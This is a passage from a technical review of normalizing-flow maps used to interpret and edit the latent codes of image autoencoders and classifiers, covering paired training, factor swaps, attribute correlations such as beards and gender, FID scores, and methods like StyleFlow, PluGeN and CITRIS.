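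It is also unclear how much the estimates matter in practice. The released configuration for the classifier uses 22, 11 and 31 coordinates, but the one for the coloured-digit autoencoder does not use the estimate and divides the code almost evenly into 22, 22 and 20. For faces, the default is 13 coordinates each for glasses, gender, beard and smiling, and 12 for everything else.

### Pairs from two sketches

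For concepts that have no labels, Esser and colleagues use just two sketches that show a change in the concept. For "roundness", one sketch has mostly round curves and the other mostly angular ones. A style-transfer network, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture while keeping the photograph's content, then turns every training photograph x into a round version xᵃ and an angular version xᵇ.

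The training pairs are (x, xᵃ), (x, xᵇ) and (xᵃ, xᵇ). The two images in a pair differ in roundness and are supposed to share everything else. This reverses the roles in the loss, so every factor except roundness, including the residual, has a correlation of ρ. The loss treats the two roundness values as unrelated, although one version is always round and the other always angular. This mismatch is harmless because the terms for an unshared factor don't depend on whether the values agree.

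A more serious problem is that the style-transfer network copies the general look of a sketch, not just its roundness. That look may include line thickness, texture, contrast and colour. If the angular sketch has denser strokes, every angular image may get denser strokes too, and stroke density will end up in the "roundness" factor. Using thousands of photographs doesn't average this out, since they are all styled with the same two sketches. Pairs with an untouched photograph also differ in that only one of the two images has been through style transfer.

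Esser and colleagues took some precautions: they trained the style-transfer network on animal faces and paintings with an added loss that favours realistic results, and both images in the pair (xᵃ, xᵇ) are processed. But they report no test of whether roundness is all that changes, and they describe the factor as "softness of contours" when they apply it to ResNet-50. Blurring a photograph also softens its contours. One could check whether the factor stays the same by repeating the training with several pairs of sketches that differ in roundness but otherwise have little in common.

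### Pairs that share too much

For coloured digits, the released code ensures that digit and colour vary independently within pairs. It is less certain that handwriting varies independently of the digit. Two 1s probably have similar amounts of ink, and the pairs provide no way to separate amount of ink from digit.

The assumption fails more clearly with photographs. Imagine 100 faces, half of them men, with 20 bearded men and no bearded women. Two faces drawn at random have the same gender half the time. In a beard pair, a bearded first face always has a male partner, while a beardless one has a partner of the same gender 53% of the time. Overall, 62.5% of beard pairs share gender, which is a correlation of 0.25 instead of the assumed zero. If the beard factor has more coordinates than it needs, filling the extra ones with gender information gives a lower loss than filling them with information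 that is uncorrelated between partners.

Pairing images more carefully would help with some labels. For example, one could balance glasses pairs for gender, because both men and women wear glasses. This doesn't work for beards, because there are no bearded women to sample.

### Concepts that go together in the data

Gender and beards are correlated, as are lipstick and makeup, and even perfectly sampled pairs would not change that. If gender and beards were independent in the imagined collection, half of the 20% of faces with beards would be women. Bearded women would then make up 10% of the collection, but it contains none.

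Esser and colleagues reduced the gender factor and the beard factor to one number each and plotted them against each other. The region for women with beards stayed empty, so the factors remained dependent although the loss favours independence. The same plot for coloured digits shows every digit in every colour. In another experiment, they used a map trained without pairs to move faces along a direction for beards, and three of the four faces shown changed gender.

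A more flexible map might make the factors independent by changing what one of them means. The beard coordinate could rank each face among faces of the same gender, so that a high value means a full beard on a man and something else on a woman. The loss would be lower, but "beard" would no longer be a good name for the factor. For correlated concepts, a better fit to the assumed Gaussian can make the factors harder to interpret.

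### Ten digits in a Gaussian

Unlike colour, which can change gradually, a digit is one of ten categories, so a factor that depended only on the digit could take only ten values. A Gaussian factor can take infinitely many, so it must also contain something that varies among images of the same digit.

The two images in a digit pair share only their class, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information because there are ten classes. If a Gaussian coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 between the two images, its values share 1.2 bits. The autoencoder's 12 digit coordinates would therefore need 14.4 bits of shared information, more than four times the amount available. At the assumed correlation, the digit class provides enough shared information for fewer than three coordinates.

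The released configuration for faces sets a target correlation of 0.975 between the two faces in a pair, in each of 13 coordinates. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, which is too little to reach that target in even one coordinate. If half the faces wear glasses and a single Gaussian coordinate separates them perfectly by sign, the two faces in a pair correlate at only 2/π, or about 0.64, in that coordinate.

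The spare coordinates have to hold things that partners don't share, such as handwriting or the encoder's random noise. The loss penalises this, and T can reduce the penalty by shrinking those coordinates. With equal numbers of digit and colour pairs and ρ = 0.9, a coordinate of variance v that partners don't share at all contributes 3.13v − ln v to the loss on average. This is lowest at v = 0.32, whereas the method assumes a variance of 1. New values drawn for the factor from a standard Gaussian will therefore typically be 1.8 times too large in that coordinate.

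So swapping the digit factor between images can still work well for replacing a 3 with a 7, but it will probably also transfer some of the other image's handwriting style. This is easy to test by measuring the variance of each digit coordinate and its correlation within pairs.

### Too many coordinates or too few

Judging by the bit counts, the category factors seem too large. But if they are too small, digit information that doesn't fit can stay in the residual, and a swap would then leave part of the old digit in place.

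To address this, Esser and colleagues reduced the residual factor of the coloured digits to two dimensions, coloured each point by its digit and saw no grouping. This is weak evidence, since a two-dimensional plot of about 30 coordinates can easily hide a difference between classes. A classifier trained to predict the digit from the residual would be a stricter test. If it did no better than chance, the digit factor would be large enough, and one could then shrink that factor gradually until the classifier started to succeed. Esser and colleagues report no such comparison of sizes, so the split into 12, 19 and 33 is a workable starting point, not a measurement of how complex each concept is.

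## Explaining and editing image models with the trained map

Esser and colleagues used their trained maps to edit images through autoencoders. They also studied classifiers by varying one factor at a time and recording how the class scores changed. Almost all the evidence is pictures and plots.

### Swapping factors between images

Esser and colleagues trained a map with two factors, animal class and a residual, for an autoencoder trained on AnimalFaces, a set of animal portraits sorted by kind of animal. They then combined the residual of one image with the class factor of another and decoded the result. The decoded pictures show an animal of the second image's class looking in the same direction as the animal in the first. Nobody had labelled gaze direction, and it stayed in the residual because animals of the same class can look in different directions.

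The animals' faces are roughly aligned, which makes swapping easier. DeepFashion is harder because its photographs show clothed people in many poses. Swapping the named factor, appearance, produced images that combined one person's clothing with another's pose. Esser and colleagues also drew the appearance factor at random from a Gaussian and combined it with the residuals of several people. This relies more heavily on the Gaussian assumption than swapping does, because the new value doesn't come from a real image.

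On ColorMNIST, a dataset of randomly coloured digits, Esser and colleagues swapped the digit, colour and residual factors in turn. The digit swap is the best evidence that a nonlinear map is useful. The sizes of the factors imply that digit class accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in this autoencoder's codes, so the average codes for a 3 and a 7 are close together. Adding the difference between those averages would probably do little to turn a 3 into a 7, yet swapping the digit factor did change the digit. Esser and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

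A swap can fail by producing a code that G cannot decode properly, which is obvious in the picture. It can also transfer something besides the named concept, which is much harder to notice. In the animal pictures, a reader can check the gaze, but it's difficult to judge whether the fur colour is typical of the class or came from the particular animal that supplied the factor, because the class factor can encode both. The printed examples also don't show how often swaps fail.

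### Straight walks and concept directions

To compare the two spaces, Esser and colleagues moved from one image to another in a straight line, first in the raw code and then in the factors. The second path is

z(t) = T⁻¹( (1 − t) · T(z₀) + t · T(z₁) )

with t running from 0 to 1. Decoded images along the raw path contained ghosting, as if two photographs had been laid over each other. Along the path through factor space, every image they show looks like a plausible single picture.

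They explain this by the Gaussian shape of the factor space, where a straight line between two likely points never passes through a point less likely than both of them. This is true of the density, but in many dimensions a point can have high density and still lie where samples rarely fall. Samples from a 64-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about 8 units from the centre, while the midpoint between two unrelated samples lies only about 5.7 units from it. Fewer than one sample in a thousand is that close. The decoder therefore has to handle unusual codes halfway along the line, and the clean pictures suggest that it can. Rotating from one point to the other at a constant distance from the centre would avoid the problem.

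Factor space also allows edits for concepts that T never learned from pairs. One applies the difference-of-means recipe to the translated codes:

v = average of T(z) with the attribute − average of T(z) without it

The edited code is then T⁻¹(T(z) + αv), where α sets the strength. The paper's printed formula averages the images themselves, but the surrounding text makes clear that it should average the encoded images. The method needs the labelled examples only after training.

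### Why adding a beard changed the person's gender

Esser and colleagues tried this on CelebA, adding a beard to four faces and removing the smile from four. The beard edits also changed the gender of three faces, which they attribute in the caption to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data.

A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Take the imagined collection of 100 faces again, with 50 women, 30 beardless men and 20 bearded men. Suppose that in factor space a beard adds a vector b and being male adds a vector g. The average bearded face contains b + g. Of the 80 beardless faces, 30 are male, so their average contains 0.375g. The difference is

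v = b + 0.625g

One full step along this "beard" direction therefore moves a woman's face 62.5% of the way towards a man's. In the imagined collection, the correlation between being male and having no beard is −0.5, close to the real value for CelebA. *Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* (Shen and Liu, 2016) reports that value as −0.52 and states that its training data, taken from CelebA, contained no women with beards.

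This happens even though the space's coordinates are supposed to be independent, because beard and gender are properties of the picture and remain correlated however one rewrites the code. Independent coordinates guarantee independent concepts only if each concept has its own coordinates, and this map was trained without any concepts.

For men, the problem is easy to fix. Averaging only over them cancels g, so v is just b. The GAN study by Shen and colleagues did something similar by subtracting one direction's component along another. But for women, a clean direction leads to a region with no training examples, so the data cannot determine what the result should look like, and the outcome depends on the editing method.

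Shen and Liu trained a network that outputs a correction to add to the photograph, with a penalty that keeps the correction small. The network added beards to women and left their hair almost unchanged. When they added beards with the 2015 model that introduced difference-of-means editing for faces, the women's hair became much shorter. *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets* (2019) describes a similar side effect, in which adding a moustache made a young or less masculine face look like that of an older, more rugged man.

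*Making Sense of CNNs* trained a beard factor on pairs and swapped it between faces. This time, women's faces stayed the same. *Making Sense of CNNs* takes this as a sign that the map learned the correct causal structure, in which gender causes beards. That conclusion is too strong, because the pairs only contain information about which attributes occur together, and a correlation doesn't show which attribute causes the other. A simpler explanation is that T learned a beard coordinate that visibly affects only men, since the training data contained no bearded women.

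Whether an unchanged face is a good result depends on the purpose of the edit. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, count respecting correlations between features among the strengths of their editing method. That makes sense if the aim is a realistic picture. But testing whether a face classifier relies on beards or on gender requires changing one without the other. An edit that turns a woman into a man doesn't do this, and neither does one that leaves her face unchanged.

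Newer editors may have less trouble with such requests. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested several models on 17 facial-hair instructions, such as adding a bushy beard, and compared their scores on male and female faces. On CelebA, three models showed a gender gap, but only two of them scored lower on female faces, and the study found no clear trend in favour of men.

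### Response analysis of classifiers

To explain a classifier, Esser and colleagues first trained one to recognise the digits in ColorMNIST, with an accuracy of about 97%. They cut it just before its last layer, which leaves a code of 64 numbers and a G that consists of a single linear layer. After training T to separate digit, colour and a residual, they ran the following procedure:

1. Translate the code of a test image into factors.
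2. Change one factor by a random step and keep the others fixed.
3. Translate the result back through T⁻¹ and let G compute the class scores.
4. Record the log-probability of each class and the predicted class, then take another step.

The steps form a random walk with a pull towards the centre, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If u is the current value of the factor and w is fresh Gaussian noise, the next value is

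u_next = (1 − γ) · u + σ · w

where γ is the strength of the pull and σ the size of the noise. Without the pull, the factor would drift further and further from the values T met in training. With it, the variance settles at σ² / (1 − (1 − γ)²), which is 1 if σ² = 2γ − γ². For γ = 0.1, that gives σ² = 0.19 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, which happens to be the relation that training assumes between two images that share the concept.

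The paper has −γ where this formula has 1 − γ. This is probably a slip, because −γ would move the factor to the opposite side of the centre at every step. The pull is towards the centre of the Gaussian, so the correlation with the starting value gradually fades. With γ = 0.1, it falls to 0.12 after 20 steps. Esser and colleagues nevertheless describe the pull as a way to stay near the original image.

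Moving the digit factor often changed the predicted digit, while moving the colour factor hardly affected the class probabilities. The codes were also plotted with UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay close. In the plot, moving the digit factor made the code jump between the clusters of different digits, while moving the colour factor mostly kept it in the cluster where it began.

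This result is more informative about T than about the classifier. The digits have random colours, so a classifier with 97% accuracy can't depend much on colour. If the same digit is coloured twice at random, both predictions are correct at least 94% of the time. Because the answer is known in advance, the experiment is a useful check that T separated the factors.

The classifier's response to the 11 colour coordinates is a weaker check than it seems. Training keeps digit information out of these coordinates, so the classifier would barely respond to them even if they held hardly any colour. A probe trained to predict colour from them would show whether they encode it.

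The experiment on ResNet-50, the animal classifier, had no known answer. Esser and colleagues trained a map to separate greyscale, roundness and a residual. Changing the greyscale factor had little effect, but changing roundness often changed the predicted animal. They conclude that the classifier relies to some degree on the shape of contours.

That is plausible, but the roundness factor came from two sketches and may also contain blur or line thickness. The analysis also does not adjust for how far each walk moved the code z. A factor that covers a large share of the code's variance could change the prediction regardless of its meaning. One could control for this by moving a block of residual coordinates until z has shifted by the same distance, then comparing how often the prediction changes. For greyscale, a simpler control is to remove the colour from the photographs and run the classifier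 again.

A classifier also has no decoder, so there is no picture to inspect. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) tested a smile classifier on faces edited by moving along attribute directions in a GAN. The pictures showed that reducing or increasing makeup sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. A similar side effect inside ResNet-50 would go unnoticed.

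A changed prediction alone is therefore weak evidence about a concept. Oueslati and colleagues point out that adversarial examples, which are changes to an image too small for a person to see, also change predictions while staying close to the original, and they require a useful counterfactual to look plausible too. For edited classifier codes, the only such safeguard is T's fit to the distribution of real codes.

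### Image quality scores

The main numerical results in the 2020 paper are the Fréchet inception distance (FID) scores of images generated with maps trained without pairs. To compute the FID, one runs real and generated images through Inception, a standard image classifier, and records the activations at a late layer. If the real images have mean activation m₁ and covariance matrix C₁, and the generated ones have m₂ and C₂, then

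FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

For a single activation, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so the score is zero when the statistics are identical.

The two-stage VAE of 2019 is the closest model in design. It trains a second variational autoencoder on the codes of the first, and T replaces that second autoencoder. Esser and colleagues averaged their model's scores over three trials of 10,000 generated images each and took the other models' scores from the earlier paper.

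| Dataset | Two-stage VAE | Best GAN in the comparison | Autoencoder with T | Later released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 29.3 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72.9 | 55.2 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 44.4 | 30.3 | 20.2 | 19.8 |

These scores are now of historical interest, since they compare the method only with generators from 2019 and earlier.

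The scores also reflect the autoencoder as much as the map. Esser and colleagues attribute the better scores of their released code to spectral normalisation in the discriminator. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply a network can respond, and the discriminator is an additional network that helps train the autoencoder but isn't part of T. With this change, the FashionMNIST score fell by 40%. In the paper's sample pictures, the same autoencoder produces more coherent images with T than without it, but the table has no score for the autoencoder alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over the two-stage VAE is due to T.

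A good FID means T⁻¹ turns Gaussian noise into realistic codes. It doesn't show that the factors are interpretable, because rotating the factor space would mix the concepts without changing the FID. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* tests interpretability directly for sentence codes. A nearest-neighbour classifier was worse at recognising semantic roles from codes translated by an unsupervised map than from the original codes.

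### Putting numbers on an edit

Esser and colleagues report no accuracy for the swaps, the straight walks, the concept directions or the edits in the response analysis. Their sequel, *Making Sense of CNNs*, swapped six facial attributes and compared the results with those of StarGAN, a network built for editing faces. The map had the better FID for all six. But FID measures realism, so it can't distinguish a good edit from one that changes nothing, such as a beard edit that leaves a woman's face as it was.

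*Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) deals with this by computing FID twice. If an edit adds glasses, the edited faces should be closer to real faces with glasses than to real faces without them, so an unchanged image fails the test. The study also uses a classifier to check for the attribute after the edit, and several of the methods it compares exceed 90%.

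Neither score would detect a change of gender, because that requires measuring the other concepts too. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, keeps one factor fixed, changes all the others at random and uses classifiers to identify every concept in the output. Ideally, the fixed concept remains recognisable 100% of the time, while accuracy for the others falls to chance. On ColorMNIST, one could fix the digit factor and replace the colour and residual factors. A digit classifier should still identify the original digit every time, and a colour classifier should match the original colour no more often than chance.

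Papers in this field still often use pictures as evidence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) presents swaps of wall colour and object shape between simple rendered scenes as "qualitative evidence", though it also reports numerical comparisons.

Another experiment in *Making Sense of CNNs* is the closest thing to a quantitative follow-up for invertible maps on image codes. It tracked SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, as the network learned to recognise digits on coloured backgrounds. Between training steps 4,000 and 36,000, the share of variance that the classifier's code explained rose from 2.6% to 36.1% for the digit factor and fell from 38.4% to 2.8% for background colour. This agrees with the earlier response analysis and measures the size of the effect, but it comes from the same three researchers and also assumes that the factors mean what their names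 suggest.

No one appears to have independently replicated the image experiments. The code released by Esser and colleagues includes configurations for training paired maps on ColorMNIST and CelebA, so scoring swaps on those datasets with classifiers would take little extra work. Its instructions include no such configuration for AnimalFaces, DeepFashion or the ResNet-50 classifier.

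## Training the map on attribute labels or interventions

A training pair indicates only that two images share a concept. CelebA's labels identify which faces wear glasses, and a map can learn directly from such labels or from a record of which property someone changed between two pictures. The generator or autoencoder stays frozen in both cases.

### Conditioning the flow on attributes

StyleGAN is a GAN that produces photorealistic faces from codes of 512 numbers. In *StyleFlow*, Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 such faces and used Microsoft's Face API, a commercial service, to label eight attributes such as age, glasses and head pose. Another network supplied nine numbers for the lighting. Their flow T takes these attributes, a, as a second input alongside the code:

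loss(z, a) = ½‖T(z; a)‖² − log |det T′(z; a)|

This is the unsupervised loss again, except that T now has to turn the codes of every attribute combination into the same standard Gaussian. If it succeeds, the output e = T(z; a) contains no information about the attributes, because it has the same distribution for all of them. An edit then takes two lines:

e = T(z; a_old)

z* = T⁻¹(e; a_new)

Suppose a code is a single number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for neutral faces, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for smiling ones. T can compute e by subtracting the mean for the face's group and dividing by that group's standard deviation. A neutral face at 1 has e = 1, so its smiling version is at 4 + 2 · 1 = 6. A neutral face at −1 moves to 2. The edit adds 5 to the first code and 3 to the second, whereas a concept direction would add the same amount to both. Abdal and colleagues found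 that in StyleGAN, the direction of the same edit differed by up to 36° between faces.

The loss does not determine which smiling face corresponds to which neutral one. If T flipped the sign of e for smiling faces only, it would fit the data equally well, but the face at 1 would move to 2 instead of 6. In practice, one network handles all attribute values, which probably favours similar maps for similar attributes. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the edited face still shows the same person.

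Abdal and colleagues tested StyleFlow by changing a face's lighting, pose and expression in sequence, then using a face recognition network to compare the result with the original. The network matched the two in 95% of cases, compared with 55% for GANSpace, which finds directions without labels, and 30% for the linear directions of Shen and colleagues. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 5%, so the sample may have been as small as 20 faces. StyleGAN uses its latent code in 18 places, and StyleFlow changes the code only in the places that suit the edit. The rate was still 90% without this selection, so the flow probably accounts for most of the improvement.

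Training on all attributes together was important. When Abdal and colleagues trained a flow on one attribute at a time, a gender edit also changed the person's age, and a lighting edit changed the pose. They suspect overfitting, but correlated attributes would cause the same problem, since a flow that receives only the beard label cannot keep gender fixed.

StyleFlow also needs the old attributes for every edit, so a classifier has to label each image first. A wrong label can make the edit move the face too far. If the classifier labels a smiling face at 6 as neutral, T outputs e = 6, an extreme value, and an edit to "smiling" moves the face to 4 + 2 · 6 = 16 instead of leaving it at 6.

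*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* learns the conditions from the image with a separate encoder instead of using labels, and penalises overlap between their effects. Someone then has to work out what each condition means. With either labels or learned conditions, the user gets a conditional edit but no separate factors, so the vector e has no block for "smile" that one could inspect or swap.

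### Undoing an edit

In *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation*, Alharthi, Aldarmaki and colleagues (2026) apply the same two-line edit to the codes of a frozen autoencoder for coloured digits. One test they define is to undo the edit and compare the result with the original image.

The flow itself cannot fail this test. To undo an edit, one exchanges the old and new attributes:

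T(z*; a_new) = e

T⁻¹(e; a_old) = z

Apart from numerical error, this returns the original code even if T has random weights. By the same algebra, the order of several edits doesn't matter as long as the attributes are correct at every step, because e never changes. Abdal and colleagues compared sequences in which the pose edit came first or last. The final head pose differed by 1.64 on average, compared with 4.68 to 10.53 for three other methods. The remaining difference could come from classifier errors, changing the code in only some places, or an imperfect T.

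Undoing an edit is harder if someone saves the edited picture and encodes it again. The second edit then starts from E(G(z*)), which may differ from z*. Alharthi and colleagues studied this round trip with small autoencoders that represent curved surfaces by two numbers. They calculated that decoding and re-encoding preserves slight nudges to the code almost intact in one direction, but shrinks those at right angles to it by a factor of up to about a hundred. The surfaces still looked right after one round trip, but after ten they had collapsed onto thin subsets.

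Their remedy is an extra training loss that keeps E(G(z)) close to z. On photographs of faces, it reduced the average squared error over 30 round trips from 0.0073 to 0.0038, but a measure of perceptual difference rose from 0.105 to 0.125. Adding the loss requires retraining the encoder and decoder, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing model. They can avoid the problem by storing z* instead of the picture.

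Undoing an edit perfectly is also poor evidence that the edit was good, because an edit that changes nothing is just as easy to undo. Alharthi and colleagues therefore also need their other test, in which a classifier checks whether the edited image has the requested attribute.

### Giving each label its own coordinate

Wołczyk, Proszewska and colleagues (2021), in *PluGeN*, use labels to define the factors themselves. T receives only the code, and its output consists of one coordinate c_k for each of K attributes and a vector s for everything else, which plays the part of the residual factor. If an image has attribute k, c_k should follow a Gaussian around m_k = 1, and otherwise one around m_k = −1. The vector s should follow a standard Gaussian whatever the labels. Without constants, the loss is

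loss(z) = Σ_k (c_k − m_k)² / (2σ_k²) + ½‖s‖² − log |det T′(z)|

To add glasses, one translates the latent code into semantic factors, sets the glasses coordinate to 1 and translates back. The sign of each coordinate indicates the current label, so no classifier is necessary. Intermediate values give weaker or stronger versions of an attribute, even though the training labels are only yes or no.

The width σ_k starts large, so that T can arrange the codes freely, and shrinks during training to separate the two groups. The width also depends on how common each label is. Only 6.5% of CelebA's faces wear glasses, so without a correction T could reach a fairly low loss by treating every face as if it had no glasses. Wołczyk and colleagues make the Gaussian narrower for the rarer group, which gives an error on a face with glasses about 14 times the weight of an equal error on a face without them.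 For missing labels, they propose a mixture of both Gaussians but leave testing it to later work.

This loss handles correlated labels better than training on pairs does. PluGeN assumes that the coordinates are independent only among images with the same labels, so the beard and gender coordinates can be as correlated across the whole dataset as the labels are.

One coordinate can't hold everything about an attribute. It may encode whether a face has glasses and perhaps how prominent they are, but the shape of the frame has to be encoded in s. The part of s that encodes frame shape has some value even when the face has no glasses, so adding glasses also gives them a frame shape that the user didn't choose.

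On StyleGAN faces, Wołczyk and colleagues compared PluGeN with StyleFlow by changing one attribute at a time. PluGeN made the requested change in 90% of cases and StyleFlow in 86%. The largest difference was in adding glasses, where PluGeN succeeded 90% of the time and StyleFlow 70%. Both succeeded only about half the time at making people bald. PluGeN also ran about 100 times faster. However, the same Microsoft service supplied the training labels and scored the edits, so a systematic labelling error would go unnoticed. The success rate also doesn't measure whether other attributes changed.

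StyleFlow had the better FID, 32.6 against 46.5. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that FID penalises images with unusual attribute combinations. Both this and a real loss of image quality are plausible explanations, and we can't tell them apart from FID alone.

### Rare combinations of attributes

With PluGeN, a user can easily request a bearded woman by setting the beard and gender coordinates independently. With no bearded women in the data, the result depends on how T generalizes from bearded men and beardless people of both sexes. If T were linear, the beardless men would be enough to separate the effect of a beard from that of gender.

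To test such requests, Wołczyk and colleagues edited CelebA faces through a variational autoencoder and used a classifier to check pairs of attributes. They compared PluGeN with a conditional flow on the same codes and with MSP, an editor that must be trained with its autoencoder. The table shows the accuracy for some of the 20 combinations.

| Requested combination | PluGeN | Conditional flow | MSP |
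|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with beard | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Man with makeup | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Bald woman | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Man without makeup | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Woman without makeup | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that PluGeN is extremely efficient at uncommon combinations of attributes and that the conditional flow works well only for common ones. The results for bearded women support this, but the conditional flow was twice as accurate as PluGeN for bald women and much better at removing makeup. PluGeN is therefore better only for certain combinations, and the two methods hardly differ on average.

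When PluGeN generated new faces with attribute combinations taken from real CelebA faces, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69. The score fell to 0.44 when each attribute was chosen independently, but was still the best of the four methods. Some of the independently chosen combinations were impossible, such as bald people with blond hair. The classifier is another source of error because it learned from the same correlated data and may use a beard as evidence that a face is male.

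Molecular properties are harder to change independently than facial attributes. Wołczyk and colleagues also applied PluGeN to molecules, where fat solubility and ease of synthesis have a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.5. Their table lists it once as positive and once as negative, so one of the signs must be wrong. Both properties depend on the molecule's structure, and the researchers point out that it may be impossible to change one without the other.

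The results also depend on the quality of the frozen model. Wołczyk and colleagues repeated the experiment on autoencoders trained under weaker or stronger pressure to make their codes Gaussian. Halving the pressure from its standard setting reduced the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.45. They conclude that the flow cannot separate attributes in a code that lacks structure. This is a concern for the hidden layers of classifiers, which are usually trained without this pressure.

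### Learning from known interventions

Labels describe images as they are, and in existing photographs the attributes come in whatever combinations people happen to have. An intervention deliberately changes one property. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) trained a flow on the codes of a frozen autoencoder, using videos of rendered objects. The object's position, rotation, shape and colour, together with the background and the spotlight, influence one another from frame to frame. At each step, every variable has a 10% chance of an intervention that overrides its normal behaviour. The training data record which variables were intervened on but not their new values.

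Let u = T(z) and u′ = T(z′) be the translated codes of one frame and the next. If I_i records whether there was an intervention on variable i, the loss is

loss = − Σ_i log p(u_i′ | u, I_i) − log |det T′(z′)|

Here u_i′ is the block for variable i, and p is a network that learns to predict it. To predict each block, p uses the whole previous frame but only that block's intervention record. An extra block, with no intervention record, holds everything else.

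Suppose an object's hue normally changes by about 0.1 between frames, and by about 1 after an intervention. If hue is in the hue block, p can use a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1, depending on whether hue was intervened on. If hue is in the position block, p is not conditioned on the hue interventions and has to use a single standard deviation of about 0.33. This raises the average loss by 0.96, so training favours putting hue in its own block.

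Correlated variables do not cause the same difficulty here. The previous frame explains much of the correlation, and interventions produce combinations that would otherwise be rare. The method also learns how many coordinates each block needs, whereas Esser and colleagues have to fix the sizes in advance.

To test the factors, Lippe and colleagues scored the kind of swap that Esser and colleagues only showed in pictures. They combined blocks from two images, decoded the result and compared it with a rendered image of the correct combination, using a separately trained network to measure the properties of both. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random, the average error was 0.07, close to the measuring network's own error of 0.05. Training the encoder and the factors together, without a frozen autoencoder, gave an error of 0.21, mostly because the rotations were wrong.

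They also tried to predict every variable from every block. On average, the correct block explained 98% of a variable's variance, while the best of the other blocks explained 4%. They sampled the variables independently for this test so that a correlation in the data could not be mistaken for a leak between blocks. The flow also worked fairly well on two object shapes that were missing from its training data, though the swap error was 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the familiar shapes.

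These are the strongest results of the three approaches, but the method needs far more information, because someone has to know which variables changed at every step. If two variables only ever change together, the data sometimes can't separate them. Each block also contains only what the interventions affect. In one of the paper's examples, an intervention moves a ball to another box without changing its position inside the box. The ball's block then encodes which box it is in, while its position inside the box goes into the extra block.

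Simulators and robots can provide such data, but photographs of people usually can't. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses the flow version of CITRIS to find the variables of changing systems in image sequences, and it too supplies the intervention targets.

| | Conditional flow | Labelled coordinates | Known interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Codes with all attributes | Codes with labels | Successive images and a record of interventions |
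| Extra input for an edit | Current attributes | None | None |
| Correlated attributes | Conditions on all of them together | Allows correlated coordinates | Uses the previous frame and interventions |
| Rare combinations | Extrapolates | Extrapolates | Interventions can supply examples |
| What the user gets | A conditional edit | One coordinate per attribute | One block per variable |

### Factors that cause one another

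If gender influences whether someone has a beard, a change of gender should probably change the beard too, while a change of beard should leave gender alone. None of the edits above makes this distinction. Jin, Tao and Zhai (2026), in *FlexCausal*, build it into the distribution of the factors. The user supplies a graph of which factors influence which, and each factor u_k is the sum of a learned function of its causes and an independent noise term:

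u_k = f_k(causes of u_k) + n_k

A separate normalizing flow learns the distribution p_k of each noise term, which can have several peaks. Subtracting the effect of the causes doesn't change volume, so the log-likelihood is simply

log p(u) = Σ_k log p_k( u_k − f_k(causes of u_k) )

To edit a factor, one changes its value, keeps the noise terms of the factors that depend on it, and recalculates those factors.

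Jin and colleagues tested this on rendered images whose properties follow distributions with several peaks. They used the total information coefficient, which has a maximum of 100, to measure how closely the factors matched the true properties. The score was 89.5 with the flows and 75.8 with plain Gaussian noise. This test favours flows because the data were deliberately non-Gaussian. On faces, with age and gender as causes of baldness and beards, their model scored 37.2 and CausalVAE, an earlier causal model, scored 33.0. CausalVAE did slightly better on a second measure.

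FlexCausal trains its own encoder and decoder with labels, so these results do not come from a frozen model. But the formula doesn't depend on how u is produced, and the formula could replace the independent Gaussians in the loss of an interpretation map.

The additive noise is still a poor match for beards, because it lets gender shift the distribution of the beard factor but not change its shape. Men fall into two groups, with and without beards, while women fall into only one, so no shift can turn one distribution into the other. A flow that takes the causes as an input, like the conditional flow in StyleFlow, could also change the shape, but the user would still have to supply the correct graph.

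## Showing what a network has learned to ignore

Changing one factor of a latent code shows how a model responds to information the code contains. But a classifier's code also omits information about the input, and no map on the code can recover it. If images of a cat on grass and the same cat on snow have the same code z, they also have the same T(z), because T's only input is z.

ResNet-50 reduces a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which consists of 49,152 numbers, to a code of 2,048 numbers. Any continuous map that does this must give some different images the same code, and the images that share a code typically form a set of about 47,000 dimensions. An invariance is a property of the input that can change without changing the code. Some invariances are useful, such as the background when the task is to recognise a cat. Finding out which invariances a network has learned requires information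 that its code lacks.

### Separating what the model keeps from what it drops

In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer get this information from an autoencoder, which they train independently of the model they want to explain. The encoder A turns an image x into a code y = A(x), which has 128 numbers for faces and animals, and the decoder D rebuilds the image from y. Since D(y) looks much like x, y must contain most of what is visible in the image, including things the model under study has discarded.

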